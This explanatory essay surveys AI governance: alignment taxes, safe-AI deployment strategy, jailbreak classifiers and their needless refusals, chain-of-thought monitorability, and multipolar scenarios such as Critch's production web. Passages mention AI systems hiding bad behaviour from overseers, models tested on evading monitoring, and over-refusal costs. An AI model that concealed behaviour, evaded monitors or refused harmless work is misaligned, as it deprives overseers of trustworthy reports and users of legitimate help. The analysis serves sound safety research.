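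The four medium views assume the same range of safety costs but differ on how people will behave. The view that incentives will become right assumes that companies will learn from accidents, and Dafoe noted that this works only if recoverable accidents come before an unrecoverable one. Car makers could learn from many crashes, but a developer whose first serious failure was unrecoverable would have no earlier ones to learn from. Whether recoverable accidents come first matters more for governance than whether safety costs 30% or 60%, because it determines whether regulators can safely wait for evidence.

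Dafoe gave no data for these ranges and offered them only as one possible way to describe people's views. He also included "we don't know" as a separate view. Uncertainty is a reason to start early, since nobody can build an international regime in the months after learning that safety is hard. It is also a reason not to begin with the strongest kind of body, because if safety proved easy, people would have accepted the danger of a world monopoly unnecessarily.

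### Accident, misuse and structure

In the agenda, Dafoe said that safety researchers concentrated on accidents and neglected what he called systemic risks, which emerge when many agents compete and cooperate. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) broadened this into an argument about how people classify harm from AI. Analysts usually divided such harm into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Misuse is when someone uses a system unethically, for example by making a fake video to disrupt politics.

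Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories drew attention to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which comes from how technology changes people's incentives. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. A war could follow even if every AI system worked as intended, no one misused one, and the fighting involved no AI.

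They suggested identifying structural risks by asking whether a risk would remain if one person or organisation behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a less malicious user would not misuse a system. With a structural risk, changing one participant's behaviour makes little difference. They compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

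Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018 shows why the distinction matters. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so a better vision system would not have prevented the death. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended regulation and legal liability to change the pressures on such engineers, and noted that countries have no common authority that could change the pressures on them.

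The Uber case also shows that the three categories overlap, since the crash was both an accident and a result of bad incentives. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author argue that structure is mainly a perspective from which to examine any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but people can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed. A commenter on the post objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, arguing that the engineers had chosen appearances over safety.

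Calling a risk structural can also excuse the people involved. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He thought "accident" leaves more room for blame, as with the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. His point is strongest where only a few companies can build the most powerful systems, because a change in one of them could then matter a great deal.

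### Inside governance or beside it

The agenda's outline puts AI safety inside AI governance, but a footnote seems to contradict this. Dafoe writes there that the two can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work of building beneficial AI, which would put every useful piece of work in exactly one field. The outline and the footnote are compatible if the outline lists what governance researchers need to know and the footnote divides the work between the two fields. Governance researchers would then study how difficult and expensive alignment is, and safety researchers would solve the alignment problem.

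Dafoe alternated between the two framings. In his 2017 talk, he presented safety and strategy as "two broad ways" to reduce the risk of an extremely bad outcome. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he placed the question of how difficult safety is inside the technical landscape. The slides for his *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* place safety itself in the technical landscape and include a fourth cluster, policy, which covers turning long-term goals into near-term action.

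In the 2022 chapter, Dafoe went furthest towards treating alignment as part of governance. He compared alignment to the old problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties. In both cases, someone delegates a task to an agent that knows more than they do and may have different aims. Societies have partial solutions, such as oversight, transparency and whistleblower protection, and he thought alignment research would benefit from people who study them. The comparison is useful, but Dafoe recognised that it is limited because an AI system may be far more intelligent than its overseers, who might not even know what questions to ask.

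Technical researchers had less reason to see alignment as one part of governance. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated the two as parallel fields, supporting policy work but leaving it out of their paper. In 2022, Hendrycks and colleagues did roughly the opposite of Dafoe by including the safety of the wider setting in which AI systems are used among the problems of machine learning safety. Dafoe thanked Amodei, Jan Leike and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all prominent safety researchers, for comments and related work, but this is weak evidence that any of them saw alignment as a branch of governance.

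Neither framing fits all the work. Dafoe's production function includes norms for reporting risks as an input to safety, so a rule that protects whistleblowers belongs to both fields. He also asked whether engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could check the objectives without learning as many technical secrets. Only technical researchers could do this, but it would mainly be useful in agreements between rivals. The choice of framing matters most to people deciding what to fund. A donor who sees alignment as part of governance, rather than as a separate field, has to ask who will use the research and why, instead of leaving that to others. Dafoe took up this question in a 2020 essay.

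## The cost of safe AI and the problem of getting it adopted

Whether developers use alignment research depends partly on what it costs them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano included this cost in his overview of the field in a 2019 talk, "Current work in AI alignment", and published the talk's main slide in *AI alignment landscape*. He divided the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with AI's effects on the world. Competence means that a system is good at whatever it tries to do. A medical system that aims at the patient's recovery but miscalculates the dose is incompetent, while one that aims only at a good rating from the patient is misaligned. Christiano and Andrew Critch later disagreed about how much of the danger lies in the third part.

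Christiano applied the alignment tax only to the first part. Developers already have a commercial reason to make their systems competent, since a product full of mistakes sells badly. According to *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he distinguished two responses. Technical researchers can reduce the tax, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Other people can get developers to accept it, by persuading them one at a time or by helping them agree to accept it together.

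Dafoe had treated alignment as part of governance, whereas Christiano counts some governance work as part of alignment. His reason is that aligned AI can be achieved partly by getting developers to accept the "alignment tax", meaning whatever they give up by choosing aligned AI. He places other governance work under coping with AI's effects. Better coordination between developers would often help with both alignment and coping with those effects.

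### Three kinds of tax

"Tax" covers several different costs, which Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separated. Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, and most of his examples come from its products:

- A performance tax means that the aligned model does some tasks worse than the unaligned one. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra compute needed to make up the difference. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.
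- A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, such as researchers' time, compute and pay for people who rate the model's answers. InstructGPT was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Leike's rough guess was that this training cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one that is aligned enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By 2022 it took about three, because OpenAI could reuse much of its data and code.

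Development costs depend little on a model's size, so they matter less as models get bigger. A performance tax affects every use of the product, and Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tight safety restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. The competing products Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike pointed out that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is only suggestive.

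Even a company without rivals would have a financial reason to avoid safety measures, because it would earn less from a weaker model and lose sales for every day it delayed release.

### Two firms and one rule

An example with invented numbers shows how the two responses work. Two firms share a market worth $100 million a year, and each can sell a safe or an unsafe version of the same AI service. If their versions perform equally well, the firms split the market evenly. Each percentage point by which one firm's version performs better moves $2 million in sales to that firm. The safe version also saves its seller $5 million a year in accident and lawsuit costs. The table gives one firm's yearly sales plus any such savings, in millions of dollars.

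| The firm's choice | Rival sells the safe version | Rival sells the unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, if safety costs 20% of performance | 55 | 15 |
| Unsafe, if safety costs 20% | 90 | 50 |
| Safe, if safety costs 2% | 55 | 51 |
| Unsafe, if safety costs 2% | 54 | 50 |

When safety costs 20%, the unsafe version earns a firm $35 million more whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore sell it, and each ends up with $50 million instead of the $55 million it would have if both had been careful. When safety costs 2%, the safe version earns $1 million more whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it without being told to. The two versions are equally profitable at 2.5%, where the sales a careful firm loses equal the $5 million it saves.

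A rule that requires both firms to sell the safe version also gets it adopted, even when safety costs 20%, and leaves each firm $5 million better off than without the rule. But a firm that cheated would gain $35 million. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed $70 million to deter cheating. If researchers cut the cost of safety to 10%, cheating gains only $15 million, and a fine of just over $30 million is enough. Technical work can therefore make a rule much easier to enforce even if it doesn't make the rule unnecessary. The lower cost also matters if the rule doesn't cover a third firm, perhaps in another country, because that firm's unsafe version would outperform the other two firms' versions by the full cost of safety.

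Unlike the firms in this example, real firms may not welcome the rule. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who by then had joined the AI company Anthropic, rejected the common view that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. A firm that thinks the safe version saves it nothing would see no gain from the rule either. If many developers are like that, a voluntary agreement is unlikely, and governments would have to impose the rule.

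### The deployment problem

Karnofsky wrote a series of essays on the adoption of safe AI in 2022, while he was still at Open Philanthropy. He used a method he called nearcasting, answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were about to arrive in a world much like the present one. He admitted that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, but he thought it was easier to be concrete about the near future, and an early arrival would also leave people the least time to prepare.

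Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It can wait six months to two years for the sake of safety before a rival is likely to deploy anything comparable. He also imagined an international agency that tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. Magma has to weigh what Karnofsky called action risk, the chance that its own system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, against inaction risk, the chance that someone less careful builds such a system if Magma holds back.

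Karnofsky divided what follows into three phases. In the first, Magma does not yet have AI that is both powerful and reliably aligned. In the second, it does, but less careful developers could still deploy dangerous systems. The third begins once that danger has become very small, and the main worry is then that people will misuse AI that does what they tell it. The deployment problem spans the first two phases, so it continues after Magma succeeds at alignment.

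Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compared the situation to a race in which a single mine could endanger all the runners. He listed six things that careful companies and governments could do:

- Align their own systems. Developers could build AI with limited aims, use some systems to check others, or examine a model's inner workings. The market may not reward enough of this work. Training away visible bad behaviour makes a product fit to sell, but it may also teach the system to hide that behaviour until people can no longer stop it.
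- Assess the threat and demonstrate it to others. A rival that doubts the danger has little reason to use Magma's alignment method, even if Magma gives it away.
- Avoid races through deals, from sharing safety information to merging. Such deals need the other company's consent, and they have to comply with competition law.
- Share information selectively. Developers could publish safety techniques while guarding a model's weights, because a thief who copied the weights would have the system without necessarily having its owner's caution. Protecting them against a hostile government may take far more security than a business normally needs.
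- Monitor projects around the world. Companies could first promise not to deploy systems that fail certain tests, and governments could later turn those promises into regulations and treaties. An alignment method doesn't reveal who is working without it.
- Deploy safe systems for defence. These could find and repair security holes, or compete with dangerous systems for money and influence.

Defensive deployment depends most directly on alignment, since a misaligned defender would add to the danger. It may still fail if attacking is much easier than defending, because dangerous systems could then do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. Karnofsky thought governments might then have to suppress dangerous projects, if necessary by military threats or cyberattacks. As a last resort, Magma might argue for taking a real risk with its own system rather than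 leaving worse ones unopposed. He wanted a high bar for that, because any developer is likely to think the world is better off with itself in the lead. Other writers discussed the same choice in terms of a pivotal act, a single use of powerful AI by one group to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system, but Karnofsky did not favour that framing.

Karnofsky's scenario may be more favorable than reality. He assumed that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other, and that Magma has a lead of at least six months. Without that lead, Magma could not wait for its alignment work to finish, and far more would depend on deals and monitoring, the measures it controls least. No agency like the one he described existed in 2022. He thought it was too early to push for a regulator, and recommended working out how to judge whether a system is dangerous and training people who could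 monitor AI projects.

### Whether a low cost is enough

Karnofsky thought the outlook would be nerve-wracking even if alignment were relatively easy. A safe system might take only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, but so many developers might try to build one without the extra effort. Technical researchers can reply that the extra effort could fall well below 10%, or disappear. Every developer would then choose the safe version out of self-interest, as the two firms do at 2%, and there would be little need for governance.

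InstructGPT is good evidence for this reply. Its training made early versions worse at some question-answering and translation tests, but OpenAI reversed most of the decline by mixing in some of the original training data. People who compared answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tax was negative for most uses, because customers wanted a model that tried to help them. The comparison did not cover content restrictions, which Leike thought might carry their own tax.

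Anthropic has measured how much one safeguard adds to a model's compute use and needless refusals. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate programs that screen conversations to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version raised compute use by 23.7% and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor in which lightweight classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The successor refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and its developers report a fortyfold cut in compute use, though they measured this against their own baseline and not the first version. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got full answers to all eight of the testers' dangerous questions. For this safeguard at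 least, researchers strengthened protection while reducing the compute it needs.

Safety training has sometimes reduced capability much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They gave an open model with 32 billion parameters five rounds of training on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe replies. One set of replies contained short, immediate refusals, and the other contained long reasoning. They then measured the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

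| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost harmless but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The long replies lowered its score by only seven points, but it still gave harmful answers nearly a third of the time. The tradeoff also varied between models. With the long replies, a second model lost one point on a test of graduate-level science, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost eight points and became no safer.

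These figures probably overstate what a large company would lose. Huang and colleagues used a simplified procedure, adding a small amount of safety training after all the reasoning training. They also noted an earlier finding that one of the same datasets could improve some reasoning scores. Later methods try to avoid the loss. During safety training, some freeze the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes training on examples of moderate difficulty with rewards that a computer can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that such methods reduce the loss but don't eliminate it, though what remains is slight.

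The cost of monitoring a model is harder to estimate. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, which developers can read for signs of cheating or deception. In March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, argued that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up some kinds of training that would make the written reasoning less trustworthy.

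OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) then examined a different tradeoff between safety and performance. OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much initial training compute as the smallest, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model would take more compute per answer and slightly reduce capability. OpenAI thought this tradeoff might become necessary as models take on riskier work. It did not give a single figure for the extra compute and lost capability, trained each model only once, and did not account for the extra time that users might have to wait.

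OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its safety card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls keeping models monitorable a core goal. It also says that the worrying results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

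Some safety experts worried more about what other companies would do. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they feared that OpenAI's use of a looped transformer, a more efficient design, would encourage competitors to go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor, so the drop cannot simply be attributed to a choice of efficiency over safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He was asking developers to accept the tax together, which is the governance response in Christiano's scheme.

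Better methods might make monitoring less expensive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But developers cannot count on more capable models being easier to monitor. In experiments on small models, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable link between capability and monitorability.

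The technical reply is therefore strongest where safety also improves the product. InstructGPT spread because customers preferred it. A readable chain of thought does little for most customers, and protection against a worldwide catastrophe mostly benefits people who aren't paying for the service. In the example of the two firms, both chose the safe version at a 2% cost because it also saved each of them $5 million. Had it saved them nothing, both would have skipped it at any cost above zero. The question for governance is whether the developer gains enough from safety to cover its cost, and for the largest risks it may gain very little.

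Future costs may also differ from present ones. Leike expected that the alignment methods of 2022 would stop working once models did work that people struggle to evaluate, and that developers would need AI to help them judge it. He hoped to use AI for alignment research, where a high performance tax would matter much less because the models would not have to compete for customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise its cost to only 11% of the model's. But delay would still matter. Leike wrote that if alignment fell behind the growth of AI's abilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he called "a very difficult coordination problem".

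## Could aligned systems still bring about a catastrophe?

Leike feared that alignment would fall behind AI's growing abilities. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, feared a catastrophe even if alignment kept up. He thought that AI systems that each served their owners well could, by competing and trading with one another, cause people to lose control of the economy and eventually die out. If so, disaster could follow even if every developer accepted the alignment tax.

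### One person, one system

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how 29 technical research directions might affect the chance of human extinction. They focused on extinction because it is more concrete than other catastrophes and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. Their concern was "prepotent" AI, which would change the planet at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop. They did not assume that such AI would be superintelligent, or even that it would match people at every task.

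Critch and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, sorted the research by who hands a task to whom, which they called delegation:

| Delegation | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| One person to one system | Does the system do what its owner wants? |
| One person to many systems | Do systems that work well alone also work well together? |
| Many people to one system | Whose wishes does the system follow when people disagree? |
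| Many people to many systems | What happens when systems with different owners compete and bargain? |

Alignment research mostly deals with the first row, and solving that problem would leave the last row open. Suppose 20 fishing companies of equal size each tell an AI system to catch as many fish as it can sell. Every system obeys, and together they empty the sea. One company could do little to prevent this alone, since halving its catch would reduce the total by only 2.5%. More obedient systems would not help, because the problem is what the owners ask for when they have no agreement with one another.

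Critch also worried about scale, because people will hand tasks to AI systems and release systems into new settings an enormous number of times. For a 55% chance that a million such actions all avoid disaster, each would have to be about 99.99994% safe. A method that makes one system safe enough for its owner may therefore fall far short of what society needs.

### Why Critch gave alignment work low marks

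Later in 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten fields by how much new contributions would reduce the risk of extinction or something comparably bad. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. He also scored each field's value for learning to think about the problem, and agent foundations did well on this measure despite its low score for reducing risk.

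| Field | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model reaches its outputs | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | How to hold AI systems and their makers to account | 8 | 3 |
| Computational social choice | How to combine many people's preferences | 7 | 7 |
| Fairness | How to stop systems from treating people unfairly | 6 | 5 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 |
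| Side-effect minimisation | How to avoid unintended harm during a task | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of decisions and agency | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How to train systems that interact | 2 | 6 |
| Preference learning | How to infer what people want | 1 | 4 |
| Robustness to new conditions | How to keep systems reliable outside training | 1 | 4 |

The two fields at the bottom were popular among alignment researchers, and Critch expected both to succeed. Companies would pay for this research anyway, because they need reliable products that give customers what they want. More of it would mostly let them release powerful systems sooner, leaving governments less time to negotiate treaties. He thought the same of alignment research in general. He also disliked using aligned AI to police other AI, which he thought came close to taking over the world in the name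 of safety.

Critch gave high marks to research that could help people govern AI. Regulators find it hard to demand something that nobody knows how to do, and a company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the method is ten years of research away than when it is one year away. Critch wanted computer scientists to anticipate such demands and have solutions ready. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, replied that some demands need no new science. Regulators already require medical equipment makers to document development and testing, and can keep a product off the market if the records are poor. Governments could impose the same duties on AI companies.

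Christiano disputed the low marks. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. With reliability at 4, it waits until speed reaches 6. If research raises reliability to 6, the company releases at a speed of 4, which is sooner but also safer. Critch thought reliability mattered so much to companies that they would wait for a fixed level of it, in which case research changes only the release date. OpenAI's experience partly supports both views, since its alignment work led to faster releases, as Critch would expect, but also to better models.

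Christiano also thought that Critch had skipped the most direct argument for alignment, which is that developers who can control what their AI systems try to do can prevent them from competently pursuing something nobody wants. Aligned AI could also help people draft and negotiate agreements without taking over the world.

### The production web

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked for more detailed arguments. Critch responded with a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The main one, which he called the production web, goes as follows:

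1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some use robots to build almost anything. One develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
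3. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers in these firms, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become plentiful and very cheap.
4. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Lawyers struggle to prove harm, because competition law looks at the welfare of consumers, who are getting bargains.
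5. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone is sure that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms' facilities and cannot shut them down.
6. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changed the details, but the ending stayed the same. In one version, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow richer until stricter countries give way. He called this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome depends little on who takes which step. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep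 going and that person catches up, no matter who is in front.

On this view, realigning or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch recommended reducing competitive pressure and helping firms cooperate, as well as giving AI systems strong preferences against sidelining people. He thought both approaches were arguably necessary. He counted Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work on structural risk among the earlier successes of this way of thinking.

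The story assumes fierce competition throughout. One reader objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel against automation. Either would slow the process and give people more time to react, but would not reverse it.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought Critch's story was about misaligned systems. In his view, a firm that served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would not spend the proceeds on something its shareholders didn't want. Critch had described firms whose real objectives lay in opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce successful business practices, and Christiano saw this as alignment failing inside each firm.

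Christiano asked what an aligned AI chief executive would do at each stage of the story. If board members became unsure whom the company was serving, it could explain this to them. If other firms were behaving badly, it would want human help to stop them, since the outcome would be a disaster by its own standards too. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to secure electricity for its factories. The story required such a system to let its owners die at some point while trying to help them, and he could not find that point.

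Christiano also did not think competition would force aligned firms to abandon people, because keeping people alive and comfortable costs little in a very rich economy. He estimated that if one group reinvested 95% of its income and spent the rest on human needs, while most of the economy reinvested 99%, the group would lose about half its share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is about 31%. He added that taxes usually move far more money than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. He saw more danger in war or theft, which could take the group's property outright.

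Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2013 race model, extended the argument from boards to governments. An AI adviser aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination will warn the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else are about to die. Those governments already regulate companies for much weaker reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Only a few of them would need to agree, and they could slow down a good deal and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take huge risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

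### Critch's answer

Critch replied that the AI chief executive in his story starts out closely aligned. Regular meetings with the board keep its decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board finds that the meetings make the company slower than its competitors, and tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may warn that its decisions will drift, but the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement, and competition law may hinder one. In the fishing example, 20 honest advisers could tell 20 companies that the sea was emptying, and each company would still gain by fishing until someone enforced a quota.

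Christiano doubted that a system counts as aligned if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants. He considered this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He expected companies to align their systems enough to gain an advantage, but possibly not enough to keep humanity safe.

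Critch also offered a version with two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction in one culture starts to put efficiency first, in steps too small to alarm either side's leaders. This gives its culture an advantage, and the other culture lets a similar faction grow to keep up. Because the factions have simple aims, they can bargain with each other more easily than the cultures can. Christiano asked for a concrete case. American and Chinese manufacturers could share their methods, but firms that gave them away would lose to firms that charged for them. Critch answered that highly automated firms might strike deals that benefited both, such as charging each other lower prices. His answer explains how the firms could trade well, but not why they would cooperate better than the people they work for.

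The race model partly supports Critch, since its teams knowingly accept a risk of disaster for a chance of winning. But in the production web, continuing to the end kills every owner, which nobody would knowingly choose. The story therefore works only if owners stay unsure of the danger until they can no longer act, and honest, capable advisers would shorten the time they remain unsure. Critch's case is strongest where the harm comes slowly and each step looks tolerable, or where a rival's lead seems more frightening than the distant danger.

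### What would settle it

Critch and Christiano both thought that aligned systems would not automatically bargain well, and that progress on either alignment or cooperation would help with the other. Rohin Shah thought that fixing either failure would make the story implausible. Part of the dispute between Critch and Christiano was about words, since Critch could call a system "imperfectly aligned" that Christiano would call "misaligned". The rest was factual. Christiano thought that aligned systems could protect human interests with very little competitive disadvantage, so the main difficulty was aligning each system. Critch thought the disadvantage would be large, because without agreements anyone who protected human interests alone would fall behind.

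They disagreed about where a new researcher would do most good. Critch did not want Christiano to leave alignment, but he wanted newcomers to work on cooperation, because companies had their own reasons to align their systems. He put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system or group at 3% or less. Shah, who put the risk from misalignment at about 10% without special effort to prevent it, was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the other risks. These were personal judgements, not derived from data.

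Companies that hand decisions to AI managers could supply better evidence. When owners lose control of something they care about, investigators can ask whether the AI system hid or misdescribed what it was doing. If it did, better alignment would have helped, as Christiano held. If it warned the owners truthfully and they loosened supervision anyway because their competitors had, the case would support Critch. If companies that keep regular human review grow almost as fast as those that drop it, Christiano's estimate of the burden of supervision looks right, but if they lose most of their customers within a few years, competition is as strong as Critch feared. Shulman's argument needs evidence about whether government leaders who receive the same clear warning act together to restrain their own companies.

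### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Krueger and others, revived the worry in a broader form. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people lose that influence, and a loss in one area can cause losses in others, since economic power can buy political power. The result could be a permanent loss of human control without any sudden takeover.

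Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to several earlier works, including a 2023 one by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which described companies handing control to AI to work faster and trade with other automated companies. They also cite a 2019 essay in which Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. Christiano therefore accepted that people could lose control slowly, but doubted that it would happen if each system were aligned.

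The 2025 argument partly avoids his objection, because a firm could serve its shareholders faithfully while people who own little lose their wages and then their political influence. Kosoy had described a similar outcome in 2020, in which AI obeys a small minority that abuses its power. Christiano asked her why governments could not use aligned AI to represent their citizens. Under the 2025 argument, governments could do so but would have less reason to. Dafoe had made the same point about dictators who no longer need the consent of their soldiers. This makes the loss of most people's influence easier to believe than the production web's ending, in which the owners die too.

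*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI wears down economic and political systems until they are likely to collapse. It points out that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is doubtful if institutions are collapsing, since a failing economy might not keep building chips and power stations. The assumption is more plausible in the production web, where the factories work better than ever but people have lost control of them.

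## Theory-of-impact analysis: choosing work by tracing its path to an effect

Critch based his low ratings of alignment research on guesses about who would use the research and what they would do with it. People who work on AI risk use the term "theory of impact" for a chain of guesses like this, which leads from a piece of work to the good outcome someone expects from it. Writing the chain down makes it easier to find the step most likely to fail.

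Someone doing this analysis first decides what outcome they want, then works out which decision would bring it about, who will make that decision, and what that person will need to make it well. They then ask whether their own work would provide that. Karnofsky's 2022 story about the company Magma was an elaborate version of this exercise.

Suppose a researcher is developing an alignment method and wants no leading developer to release a misaligned system. The developers' executives decide what to release, and they need a method that works, arrives in time and costs no more than they will pay. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method works, a 50% chance that it is then ready in time, and a 10% chance that every leading developer then uses it. The chance of all three is 2.5%. Raising the chance that the method works by ten points, to 60%, lifts the total to 3%. Raising the chance that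 every leading developer uses it by ten points, to 20%, lifts the total to 5%, a gain five times as large, because adoption is the least likely step.

Gains may also be much harder to make at a weak step, since a step is often weak because nobody knows how to strengthen it. The researcher therefore still has to judge how much a year's work would change the estimate for each step.

### Three pictures of advanced AI

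Dafoe applied this kind of reasoning to AI governance in a September 2020 essay, written mainly for people who care most about humanity's long-term future. He began with what advanced AI might look like, because people who picture it differently will fear different outcomes and choose different work.

In the superintelligence perspective, set out in Bostrom's book, one or a few AI systems far surpass people. Anyone who expects this soon should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build such a system and help them with safety expertise, culture and organisation. Besides alignment, Dafoe saw two governance problems here: managing competition between developers, and "constitution design", or deciding who controls the system and who shares in what it produces.

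The ecology perspective replaces the single system with many varied systems, some resembling agents and others services or corporations. Eric Drexler expected many narrow services, each better than people at its own task, and thought developers could build these more safely than one general agent. Hanson imagined machine workers displacing people economically without any single moment of takeover.

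Most economists and policy analysts are closest to the general-purpose technology perspective, which treats AI like steam power or electricity. Even unremarkable AI could make surveillance cheaper, lower workers' share of income or shift military power. Dafoe compared these effects with the structural risks of the combustion engine, which included urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change.

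Dafoe argued that people who take the ecology or general-purpose view should spread their effort more widely, because existing governments, markets and laws will do much to shape the outcome. He thought they should also work on risk factors, conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Smoking is a risk factor for cancer, for example, and reducing it may do more good than improving chemotherapy. Dafoe's examples for AI included social media, which may have left democracies more polarised and less able to deliberate about AI.

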